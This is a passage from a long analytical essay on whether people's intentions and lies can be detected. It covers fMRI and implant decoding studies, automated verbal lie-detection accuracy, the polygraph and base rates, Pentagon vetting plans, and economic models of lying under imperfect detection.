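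The political scientist Sebastian Rosato is much more pessimistic, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, argues that great powers therefore cannot be confident that their peers are peaceful, so they build up forces and alliances, which can set off arms races and even wars.

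Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in *Correspondence*. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had argued in earlier work that states can learn from costly signals, meaning acts that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to perform, such as giving up weapons it would need for an attack. On this view a signal only has to make it more likely that a state is peaceful, as in the calculation above, rather than prove it. The other two critics, Mark Haas and John Owen, had given more weight to ideology and political institutions in their own work.

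The Americans faced an easier problem over Ukraine than the one Rosato describes, so the case doesn't refute his argument. They had to recognise preparations for a particular attack, which needs troops, fuel and ammunition in particular places. Peaceful intentions need no preparations, and a state with no plan to attack this year may make one next year. Rosato's argument is therefore strongest where someone wants assurance that another party has no hidden plan, as when an employer wants to know that nobody on the staff intends to leave.

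Like Russia, a large company planning layoffs needs many people's help. But a director who has privately decided to vote against the chief executive at next month's board meeting only has to wait, and there may be no evidence of that decision until the meeting.

### Reading the brain

A brain scanner might detect an intention that has left no other trace. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, tested this on eight volunteers using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. On each trial, the volunteers secretly chose whether to add or subtract, then kept the choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds until two numbers appeared. Two seconds later, they picked from four possible answers. These included both the correct sum and the correct difference, so their pick showed which operation they had chosen.

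The answers appeared in random positions, so the volunteers couldn't prepare to press a particular button while they waited, and the scanner was not just detecting a planned finger movement. Each volunteer completed eight runs of 32 trials. The researchers trained a program on seven of a volunteer's runs, had it label the brain patterns from the eighth as "add" or "subtract", and repeated this until every run had served as the test. In the best region, near the front of the brain, the program was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

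The 71% is the program's accuracy on patterns that each pooled about 16 decisions, so it does not mean that the program could read a single decision that accurately. For each run, the program received one pattern estimated from all the trials on which the volunteer had chosen to add, and another from all those on which they had chosen to subtract. The figure also comes from the most successful of many small regions that the researchers searched. The program had only two labels, so it would have labelled a volunteer who secretly planned to multiply as adding or subtracting.

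Other researchers have used brain scanners to look for lies, and often claim accuracies of 90% or more. But *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that these figures came from willing, reasonably relaxed people under controlled conditions. The researchers also usually told participants when to lie. *fMRI and Lie Detection* questions whether someone following such instructions is lying at all, since a lie is meant to make somebody believe something. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* explains that a brain region that becomes active when people lie also becomes active for other reasons, so activity there does not establish that someone is lying.

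A concealed information test looks for recognition instead. A burglar who sees pictures of several crowbars should react more strongly to the one he used, while an innocent person should react to them all alike. In *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019), Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues examined whether people could defeat this test by thinking differently. They scanned 20 students' brains while showing them the digits 3 to 8. In the first condition, a certain digit meant nothing to the students. In the second, it was their secret number and they had to deny knowing it. In the third, they denied it again while using a countermeasure, which is anything a person does to make a detector fail. They made the secret number less meaningful by concentrating on its font, colour and size, and made the other digits more meaningful by calling up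 personal memories connected with them.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a secret than to one without. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. When they used the average of seven brain regions known to respond in such tests, the AUC was 0.86 without the countermeasure and 0.71 with it. The students had learned the countermeasure in the scanner, with only 12 practice trials. When the researchers analysed the whole brain instead, accuracy was relatively low even without the countermeasure, which did not reduce it significantly. But with only 20 people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate drop.

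Hsu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which similar tricks reduced a scanner's accuracy at telling familiar faces from new ones to chance. Testers can improve their methods too. According to *The effect of mental countermeasures*, one version of the test that uses EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, has resisted several countermeasures. But even a test that nobody could beat would not reveal what a person plans to do. It would reveal only what they recognise, and a detective on the case would also recognise the crowbar.

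Newer systems try to turn thoughts into text. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had lost clear speech through motor neurone disease or a stroke and had electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls speaking. Three of them imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them, while a decoder turned their brain signals into text. The decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26% and 54% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of the participants tried.

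The researchers then tested the decoder on inner speech they had not asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up rising numbers, which suggests they were counting silently. When the researchers asked people to think about things like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. A decoder trained only on attempts to speak aloud could still pick up some inner speech, so an implant might reveal words that its user meant to keep private. To prevent this, Kunz and colleagues built a lock that a user opens by silently saying a keyword. In a test with one participant, the lock was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had said the keyword.

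People can picture things without words, and a program can partly work out what they picture from brain scans. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched short videos and trained a program to link each person's brain activity to the meaning of written captions. The system describes a new scan over 100 rounds, starting from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a language model suggests words to add or replace, and the system keeps the versions whose meaning best matches the scan. The descriptions could be used to pick out the video a person was watching from 100 possible videos about half the time. When people recalled a video instead, the figure was nearly 40% for those who did best at the task.

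Horikawa averaged five scans for each video in the main results, although some descriptions from a single scan were understandable. For most people, the system worked only while they deliberately pictured the video, and it did much worse in the preparation period just before. Horikawa describes the output as an interpretation, since the training captions and the language model also shape the wording. The system may also favour ordinary scenes over unusual ones, such as a man biting a dog.

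All these experiments depended on the participants' cooperation. Haynes, Kunz and Horikawa trained their decoders on data from the same people whose thoughts they wanted to decode. Kunz's participants silently spoke sentences for up to an hour, on top of earlier recordings. The concealed information test can be trained on other people's scans, but the person being tested still has to pay attention. Hsu and colleagues recruited 23 students and had to exclude three who failed to press a button on more than half the trials, which a suspect could do on purpose.

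The equipment also rules out secret use. Kunz's participants had brain surgery, and those in the other studies lay in an MRI scanner. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* describes attempts without surgery, including one that used the brain's magnetic fields to tell five imagined phrases apart at well above chance. The machine that measures those fields is expensive and cumbersome. EEG caps are cheaper, and researchers have used them to tell some silently spoken words apart, but identifying words from a short list is far easier than working out an undisclosed plan.

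Better sensors may remove some of these obstacles, but they would still record only what the brain is doing at the time. The volunteers in the 2007 experiment held an intention for less than 11 seconds and concentrated on it throughout. Someone who decides in January to resign in March will spend most of February thinking about other things, so a sensor used that month could miss the intention.

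## Detecting lies from words, voice and body

A lie detector of the kind Harris hoped for only has to determine whether someone believes what they are saying, not what they intend. If an employee says he plans to stay in his job, and a detector reliably shows that he doesn't believe it, his manager has learned most of what she wanted to know.

People are bad at detecting lies. A 2006 review cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) put their accuracy at about 54%, while guessing would score 50%. Researchers have spent decades trying to develop more accurate methods.

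### How a verbal lie detector works

Most detectors that work on text share four steps, which Loconte, Festor and colleagues set out in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026):

1. Collect statements and label each one truthful or deceptive. Researchers may ask volunteers to lie, or gather real material such as court transcripts.
2. Turn each statement into numbers, called features. These might be counts of certain words, or a long string of numbers that represents the meaning of the text.
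3. Train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features go with the "deceptive" label.
4. Test the classifier on statements that it did not train on.

One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression, multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

*s* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

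Suppose the only feature is the number of details somebody could check, such as names and times, and that training has set *w*₀ to 1 and *w*₁ to −0.5. A statement with no such details has a 73% probability of being a lie, and a statement with four has a 27% probability. Real classifiers use dozens or thousands of features. In newer systems, researchers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled lies. Alternatively, they describe the task to a chatbot and ask it whether a statement is a lie.

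A classifier learns whatever distinguishes statements labelled true from those labelled false, even if it has nothing to do with lying. To label the statements correctly, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which ones are false. They have this when volunteers describe a picture that the researchers can also see. But if researchers ask volunteers to invent a holiday, some will describe a real one with a few changes, and nobody else can tell which parts are made up.

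### Twenty-five years of results

Loconte and colleagues searched 25 years of research and found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers. They combined the results of 3,653 of these classifiers and estimated an accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval: 71.2% to 77.4%). The estimate is for tests in which half the statements are lies.

That is far better than unaided human judgement, but not much better than older methods. People who score a statement by hand against a checklist of signs of truthfulness reach about 70% accuracy. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because such different methods produce similar results.

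They also estimated how much each choice the researchers made was associated with higher or lower accuracy:

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Features that represent meaning | Word counts and similar features | +1.5 |
| Fine-tuned language models | Simple classifiers | +3.5 |
| Large language models, mostly just given instructions | Simple classifiers | −1.2 |
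| Testing on a different dataset | Testing on other parts of the same dataset | −4.7 |
| Volunteers told to lie, with no way to check what they wrote | Statements that researchers could verify | +5.7 |
| Labels inferred from something like a verdict | Statements that researchers could verify | −5.2 |

Only 36 of the 289 reports (12%) used statements that the researchers could fully verify. In 38%, the researchers told people whether to lie but couldn't verify the statements. In another 26%, they inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the opinions of human judges, who are poor at detecting lies.

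Testing was also weak, since researchers had tried only 24% of the classifiers on an independent dataset. The average drop was 4.7 points, but some detectors failed completely. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector that could identify false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about intentions.

The finding on large language models comes from only 12 reports, and the literature search ended in March 2025. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, along with the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. They used 700 statements from five published datasets, including hotel reviews, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement using seven theories of deception, one at a time, with and without passages from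 the theory's main publications.

The models' 39,200 verdicts were correct 54.6% of the time, about as often as people's are. The extra passages did not improve accuracy. The theories mostly changed which way the models guessed. The models called 88% of the statements truthful when using truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and assume that others are too. They called only 32% truthful when using the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a warning sign. Average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% whichever theory they used.

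Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models tested, but the test did not include the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which identified who wrote more than half of a set of anonymous reviews. A stronger model might also detect lies better, but recognising an author is a different problem. The model has often read other things by the same person, whereas a lie detector rarely has a speaker's earlier lies to compare with the new statement.

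### Why accuracy has stalled

The 74.4% is an average over easy and hard datasets, so a particular detector can exceed it. Miah and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model that correctly classified 92% of hotel reviews. The best system they tested reached only 68% on videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked, sometimes falsely.

Flaws in the data probably explain some of the highest scores. In the hotel dataset, which a quarter of all the reports used, the genuine reviews came from travel sites and the fake ones from people paid to invent them. A classifier can therefore score well by learning to recognise the paid writers. Miah and colleagues found that about seven of the ten reviews most similar to a fake one were also fake. Removing such shortcuts might lower the average score. Wrong labels have the opposite effect, lowering a good detector's score by counting some of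 its correct answers as errors.

Better software has helped lie detection surprisingly little. Language models improved greatly over the period that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, but the gain from fine-tuning them was only 3.5 points. Asking models to explain their verdicts didn't reliably help either, and it made all three of Miah's language models less accurate on court transcripts. Detectors may still improve, because researchers have mostly trained them on one narrow kind of lie at a time. Loconte and colleagues propose training a single model on many kinds of lies in many languages, hoping it will learn cues that apply to all of them.

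That would work only if such cues exist. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that earlier detectors had relied on quirks of their datasets. To test this, they collected arguments from people who either believed or didn't believe what they were arguing, regardless of whether it was true. In the later versions of the experiment, each volunteer chose a statement they strongly believed, such as that gluten-free bread is better only for people who can't tolerate gluten, and wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite view. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

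None of the dozens of supposed signs of lying they looked for, such as vague wording and avoiding the word "I", correlated significantly with lying in either German or English. Simple classifiers, fine-tuned models and chatbots all performed close to chance, though some had done well on older datasets. Larger models were not much better. When given simple instructions, the chatbots tended to call arguments honest, often because the facts in them were correct.

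This is strong evidence against a universal style of lying, but weaker evidence that lies never leave traces in text. The volunteers were doing much the same thing as debaters and lawyers, who argue for views they don't hold, often using true facts. They also risked nothing if a reader realized they were lying. A suspect who has to invent an alibi may find it harder to sound honest.

In one older dataset that Velutharambath and colleagues examined, people described, truthfully or falsely, the most important thing they planned to do outside work in the coming week. Classifiers trained on these descriptions had some success at detecting the lies, but chatbots did little better than chance. A standard measure of how authentic a text sounds was correlated with honesty in some collections of opinions but with lying in these descriptions of plans, so a detector trained on one subject could fail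 on another.

Real liars also tend to mix lies with the truth. For *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to write two accounts of an event in their lives, one accurate and one including lies that would gain them something, such as a larger insurance payment. The participants then marked the false parts.

One participant's car had been hit at an intersection by a driver who ignored a stop sign. The false version kept the traffic, the dog in the car and the stop sign, but added that the participant's mother had badly hurt her leg while shielding the dog. On average, lies made up about a third of the words in the deceptive accounts. More than a third of the lies drew directly on the writers' past experiences.

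The best classifier, a fine-tuned Llama model, correctly classified 64% of the accounts as accurate or deceptive. An earlier detector had reached 79% accuracy on opinions, past events and plans, but its accuracy here was only 56%, and it identified 35% of the deceptive accounts. Accounts with more lies were somewhat easier to detect, so a liar who changes only the detail that matters has an advantage over one who invents a whole story.

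These results suggest that the main obstacle is a shortage of reliable cues, and that poor data has often hidden this shortage. The words of a short statement may contain no cues at all. An honest speaker and a liar can both say "I plan to stay in this job", so a detector that receives only those words cannot distinguish them. It needs more information, such as a longer answer, an earlier message or the sound of the speaker's voice.

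### Voice, face and polygraph

Analyzing voices has helped only a little in detecting lies. The best audio-only system that Miah and colleagues tested was right 68% of the time on recordings of court trials and 62% on the videos about acquaintances. Older devices that supposedly measured stress in the voice have done worse, as *Oklahoma Study Finds Voice Stress Analysis "Testing" No Better Than Random Chance* (2007) reported.

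Using only the picture, one video system classified 82% of the trial clips correctly, but the same type of system, retrained on the videos about acquaintances, got only 54% right. Miah and colleagues think that the people in those videos could hide their reactions because the researchers had told them to lie. Another possible explanation is that the labels for the trial clips came from the outcome of the case, with a guilty verdict counting as proof of deception. A program could therefore have learned what defendants look like when juries convict them. There were also only 121 trial clips, which makes accidental patterns more likely.

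The American airport security agency spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 training staff to identify possible terrorists using 94 criteria. These included microexpressions, facial expressions lasting a fraction of a second, which were treated as signs of deception. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the programme led to racial profiling, and there is no evidence that such training works.

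The polygraph, a much older method, records at least changes in the heart and circulation, breathing, and the skin's electrical activity, according to the legal definition quoted in Stoeri (2026). An examiner compares these changes across questions and judges whether the person is lying. None of these changes is specific to lying. The National Research Council explained in 2003 that someone who fears being disbelieved can react as a liar would, and it found some evidence that this affects honest members of stigmatised groups.

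The council drew on 57 studies to conclude that the polygraph can tell lies from truth about specific events at rates well above chance. People in these studies usually lied about something like a mock theft and had no training in beating the test. Screening is harder because examiners ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information, and an honest employee may be unsure what counts.

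Screening job applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to predict future behaviour from answers about the past. Someone who lies about having used drugs may have no intention of becoming a spy, so even if a polygraph correctly detected the lie, the employer would learn very little about the risk of spying.

Examiners can also use a polygraph for the concealed information test, which has a better reputation. One participant in a debate published as CREST's *The Polygraph* calls it the best polygraph test available. But the examiner has to ask about details that only a guilty person would recognise, and an agency screening thousands of employees who may have done nothing has no such details.

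### When liars are rare

An accuracy of 74.4% can be useful when half the statements are lies, but it is much less useful when lies are rare. Suppose an employer tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lying, and the detector is right about 74.4% of the liars and 74.4% of the honest people. It catches about 74 liars but also flags 25.6% of the 9,900 honest people, or about 2,534, so only about 3% of its accusations are correct.

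If the detector were 99% accurate for liars and honest people alike, the employer would catch 99 liars and accuse 99 honest people, so half the accusations would still be wrong. For nine in ten accusations to be right, the detector would need to be about 99.9% accurate.

The National Research Council worked through a similar example for the polygraph, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It assumed a better test than the evidence supported, with an accuracy index of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The examiner can set the test to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the loyal employees, but not both:

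| Test | Liars or spies flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 74.4% accuracy | 74 of 100 | 2,534 | 3% |
| Detector with 99% accuracy | 99 of 100 | 99 | 50% |
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, set to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide when liars are rare. The stricter polygraph setting classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Calling everybody loyal would be 99.9% accurate and catch none. Loconte and colleagues found a similar problem in existing text detectors. They estimated an average accuracy of 83.6% on datasets where nine-tenths of the statements belonged to one group, which is lower than the 90% from always naming the larger group.

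An employer could treat a flag as a reason to investigate instead of as proof. Doctors do this when they follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the council pointed out that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. A second lie detector would not be enough. If it were also 74.4% accurate and its mistakes were completely unrelated to the first one's, both detectors would flag 55 liars and 649 honest people, so 8% of the accusations would be correct. Two detectors that analyse the same words would probably make many of the same mistakes.

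Human review of the verdicts may make things worse. Loconte and colleagues cite recent experiments in which human involvement tended to lower the accuracy of a good detector. A reviewer who can check bank records or call a witness is in a much better position, but investigating all 2,608 cases the detector flagged would take a long time.

Lie detectors are more useful when a detective already has good reason to suspect someone. A positive result from the 74.4% detector has a likelihood ratio of 2.9, so if the suspect had a 50% chance of lying before the test, the result raises it to 74.4%. This can add some support to an existing case, but it can't replace other evidence.

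### The Pentagon's polygraph programme

The American government has kept using polygraphs despite the council's advice. In 2025 the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense used them to find people who had leaked information (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). The Pentagon's search included senior officers, but the administration ended it within weeks (Salon, *Pentagon ends lie detector sweep as Hegseth faces leak probe*, 2025).

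Polygraphs also affect who gets a security clearance. Officials do not treat the results as conclusive, but a commentator in Defense One (2025) writes that agencies have halted clearances because applicants reacted strongly to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even with no documented disqualifying behaviour. Some applicants respond to an examiner's suspicions by volunteering minor matters, such as drug use decades earlier, which can change how much the agency trusts them.

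The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, has been trying to modernise the polygraph. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) drew on declassified slides and earlier official statements to report that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. The DCSA has also studied eye movements. According to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, the agency's 2026 budget documents described plans to collect eye-movement data in the field but listed no new money for the project.

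National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told Sternstein that using AI to analyse speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions for deception lacked scientific backing and would compound errors. They also warned that it could violate civil liberties in a field where people already have few such rights.

The first objection is well founded, because these methods perform badly outside the datasets that suit them. Whether the second holds depends on how the agency would combine the results. A voice analyser whose errors were unrelated to the polygraph's could in principle improve the overall judgement. But if both classify nervousness as lying, an anxious honest applicant will fail both tests, and the second result will wrongly seem to confirm the first.

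DCSA replied to Sternstein on 30 September that its active research for the polygraph project did not include generative AI, large language models, vocal analysis, microexpression analysis or facial action coding, a method of classifying facial movements. It added that the department would keep monitoring new techniques for possible later use.

The slides also described other AI models that researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language, but the agency did not address them. If these are conventional text classifiers, they belong to the group that averages 74.4% accuracy when half the statements are lies. The share of liars among people applying for a security clearance is presumably much lower.

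## When better detection makes lying unprofitable

Even a poor detector can discourage lying if liars face a large enough penalty. Suppose a successful lie gains the liar an amount *G*. The detector catches the lie with probability *q*, and a liar it catches gains nothing and pays a penalty *P*. Someone who cares only about the money will lie when:

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qP*

A job applicant who plans to leave after a few months might promise to stay to get a $10,000 signing bonus. If the employer has a 10% chance of catching him, it needs a penalty of at least $90,000 to deter him, or $990,000 if the chance is 1%. At 74.4%, the average accuracy of text-based lie detectors, about $3,500 would be enough. Few employers could collect $90,000 from a new recruit, so a weak detector often won't deter people who have a lot to gain.

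False alarms make deterrence harder. If the detector also flags an honest applicant with probability *f*, and he pays the same penalty, then honesty has an expected cost of *fP*. Lying now pays when:

(1 − *q*)*G* > (*q* − *f*)*P*

With *q* at 10% and *f* at 5%, the penalty has to double to $180,000. If the detector flags honest people as often as liars, no penalty will deter lying.

If the employer threatens 1,000 applicants with the $180,000 penalty and this stops all of them from lying, the detector will still flag about 50, all innocent. An employer that understands this has little reason to enforce the penalty, and applicants who realise that have less reason to fear it. Honest applicants also face an expected loss of $9,000 each, nearly the whole bonus, so many would look for work elsewhere.

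Detecting lies about intentions is especially prone to false alarms, because an applicant who meant to stay but left for a better offer looks just like one who lied.

### When liars adjust to the detector

These inequalities leave out how listeners react to the detector. If people know a detector catches some lies, they have more reason to trust a statement it hasn't flagged, so a lie it misses becomes more persuasive.

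*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models this effect. A sender will learn something that a receiver needs for a decision. Before learning it, the sender commits to a policy for what to say in each case, and the receiver knows the policy. The detector flags each lie with probability *q* and never flags a true statement. A sender who is caught faces no penalty, but the receiver learns the truth.

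To apply this to layoffs, imagine a firm that wants an employee to stay whether or not it plans to cut jobs. She thinks there is a probability *μ* that it plans no cuts, and she will stay if that probability reaches a threshold *t*. If *μ* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5, she will leave unless she hears something reassuring. The firm's best policy with a weak detector is to tell the truth when no cuts are planned. When it does plan cuts, it falsely denies them with probability:

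*μ*(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *μ*)*t*(1 − *q*)]

This formula gives the highest rate at which the firm can lie before the employee stops believing its unflagged denials and leaves. A better detector makes those denials more credible, so the firm can lie more often. In the example, it lies 43% of the time with no detector and 100% of the time when *q* reaches about 0.57.

The table follows 300 such cases. The firm plans no cuts in 90 of them and plans cuts in the other 210.

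| Chance of catching a lie | False denials of cuts | Caught | Not caught | Correct decisions by the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 90 | 210 |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 90 | 210 |
| 50% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 210 |
| 57% | 210 | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 50 | 240 |

An employee who ignored the firm and always left would also be right in 210 of the 300 cases. She therefore gains nothing from a detector that catches half of all lies. It exposes 90 lies, but the firm tells 90 more.

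Above 57%, the firm can't compensate by lying more about planned cuts, because it already lies about them every time. The employee starts to benefit, but the firm's best policy is now to sometimes announce cuts when it plans none, hoping that the detector will expose the lie and reassure her. At 75%, it does this in 40 of the 90 cases without planned cuts, and the detector exposes 30 of these lies. The firm tells just enough of them that she is still willing to stay after an unflagged announcement of cuts, even though the detector would probably have flagged a false one.

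No sensible firm would behave like this if getting caught damaged its reputation. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a sender who minded being exposed would face a trade-off that largely works against their result. Their model is most relevant to people who lose little when caught lying. They give the example of Donald Trump, whose rate of false claims rose during his first term even as fact-checkers paid him more attention. The rise fits the model, but many other things could explain it.

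The result also depends on the firm sticking to its policy. Min and Ederer considered a firm that does so only some of the time. If its commitment is weak, the employee may distrust every denial, which protects her. A better detector can then make her worse off by making unflagged denials credible enough for the firm to mislead her again.

Detection has no effect in the model if the firm can make a vague statement that is true in either case, such as "we may or may not cut jobs", because the detector can never flag it. Meta's spokesman dismissed the layoff reports as being about "theoretical approaches", a phrase that would be almost as hard to flag.

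Other models use detectors that both miss lies and flag true statements. Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, found that greater accuracy increases lying when the detector catches few lies, because the lies it misses become more persuasive, but reduces lying when the detector already catches many. A designer who cannot avoid false alarms does best with a detector that catches an intermediate share of lies, rather than as many as possible.

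In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) studied a sender who always wants the receiver to guess wrong. Such a sender is never completely honest, but a detector tuned to catch more lies encourages more honesty than one tuned to avoid false alarms. In some of their numerical examples, deceivers gained from a highly accurate detector.

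Weak detection can work much better when the two sides want similar things, as a patient and a doctor usually do. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) showed that a detector that catches fewer than half of all lies can then be enough for complete honesty, even without a fine. A liar doesn't know whether the receiver will believe the lie or detect it and react. If the two sides' interests are close enough, the small gain from lying isn't worth that uncertainty.

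If people can make only precise statements, a detector that catches nearly every lie can be worse than a moderately good one, because getting caught becomes so predictable that someone may lie to provoke the reaction. People are completely honest when detection is perfect, or when it is good but imperfect and they can also make vague statements.

### Costs of lying and of checking

Many people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) tested this in an experiment where beginners could gain by passing themselves off as experts. The share who did so fell by 40 to 45 percentage points when it required an explicit lie. In the deterrence inequality, lying has a downside for these people even when *q* is zero.

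Economists often assume that the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie, as in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). In such models, people tend to exaggerate up to a point, and listeners who expect exaggeration discount what they hear, so the lie may fool nobody.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, separate the cost of lying from the cost of deceiving. In one of their examples, a job applicant knows her own ability, but a CV has to describe it in terms of degrees, grades and past jobs, which can make her look better or worse than she is. Her payoff is:

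reader's estimate − (*c*/2)(report − literal truth)² − (*e*/2)(reader's estimate − her own estimate)²

Here *c* sets the penalty for departing from the literal content of her credentials, and *e* sets the penalty for leaving the reader with a wrong impression. The table shows exaggeration in three cases, measured in standard deviations of ability, assuming that the mismatch between credentials and ability varies as much as ability itself.

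| Lying penalty *c* | Deception penalty *e* | Average exaggeration | Reader's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% |

Raising the deception penalty makes the applicant exaggerate more, but the reader learns far more about her ability because she corrects for misleading credentials and he subtracts the exaggeration he expects. If the lying penalty rises instead, she sticks closely to her credentials, even where they misrepresent her. An AI system that punished every departure from literal truth could therefore leave people less well informed. This holds only if the reader knows how much applicants usually exaggerate. A naive reader would be better off with the stricter lying penalty.

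*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) makes the receiver pay for each inspection, whereas models of lie detection often give the receiver a detector for free. For example, a buyer faces sellers whose goods range evenly from terrible to excellent, and can pay to check whether a seller's claim is true. In the best outcome for the buyer, sellers of excellent goods describe them precisely and truthfully. Sellers of terrible goods copy those descriptions, and the buyer checks some of these claims at random. Sellers of middling goods make a vague but true claim, which the buyer doesn't check.

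Some lying has to continue in this model, because a buyer who knew that every claim was true would stop paying for inspections, and sellers would start lying again. The information from inspections is worth exactly what they cost, so the buyer's whole gain comes from the sellers of middling goods, who avoid exaggerating because they fear an inspection will make them look like the worst sellers.

That fear disappears if an inspection reveals the exact quality of the goods. A middling seller caught exaggerating is then treated as middling, so he does no worse than if he had been honest, and he may gain if he isn't inspected. Sadakane and Tam conclude that when both kinds of inspection cost the same, the buyer does better with one that reveals only whether the claim is a lie. An AI system that reads people's plans could likewise deter fewer lies than one that only flags lies, unless liars also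 pay a penalty. If it could read everyone's plans at no cost, its users wouldn't need to deter lies.

Reputation can provide such a penalty, but people adapt to it. In the repeated market experiment in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, participants with a reputation to protect switched from lies that others could detect afterwards to lies they could deny.

### Gauthier on visible dispositions

Detection might also reward honest people instead of punishing liars. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people disposed to cooperate can do better than opportunists if others can partly tell the two apart.

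His argument concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that Gauthier calls a person transparent if others can see their intentions completely. Nobody is transparent in this sense, but people often predict one another well enough to count as "translucent". Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they sometimes have to deliberate in public.

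Gauthier compared two types of people. Constrained maximisers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, while straightforward maximisers take whatever gains them most at the time. For simplicity, call them cooperators and opportunists. Let *r* be the share of cooperators in the population, *c* the chance that two cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and *e* the chance that an opportunist fools a cooperator. Everyone who neither cooperates nor exploits anybody gets the 1 point for mutual defection, unless an opportunist exploits them. The average scores are:

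cooperator: 1 + *rc* − (1 − *r*)*e*

opportunist: 1 + 2*re*

Cooperators therefore do better when:

*c*/*e* > (1 + *r*)/*r*

If half the population are cooperators, they do better than opportunists only if their chance of recognising each other (*c*) is more than three times their chance of mistaking an opportunist for a cooperator (*e*). With *c* at 80% and *e* at 20%, cooperators average 1.3 points and opportunists 1.2. If *e* rises to 30%, cooperators fall to 1.25 and opportunists rise to 1.3. Visibility helps less when cooperators are rare. If they make up only a tenth of the population, the ratio has to exceed 11, because they meet so few other cooperators.

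AI-assisted inference could raise *c* and lower *e*, for example by showing how someone treated previous business partners. That would make a disposition to lie unprofitable without anyone imposing a fine. But opportunists have an incentive to imitate cooperators, and AI could help them.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen objects that the calculation works only for one person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. With *c* at 80% and *e* at 20%, cooperators do better than opportunists only if they already make up more than a third of the population, so a society of opportunists could stay opportunistic.

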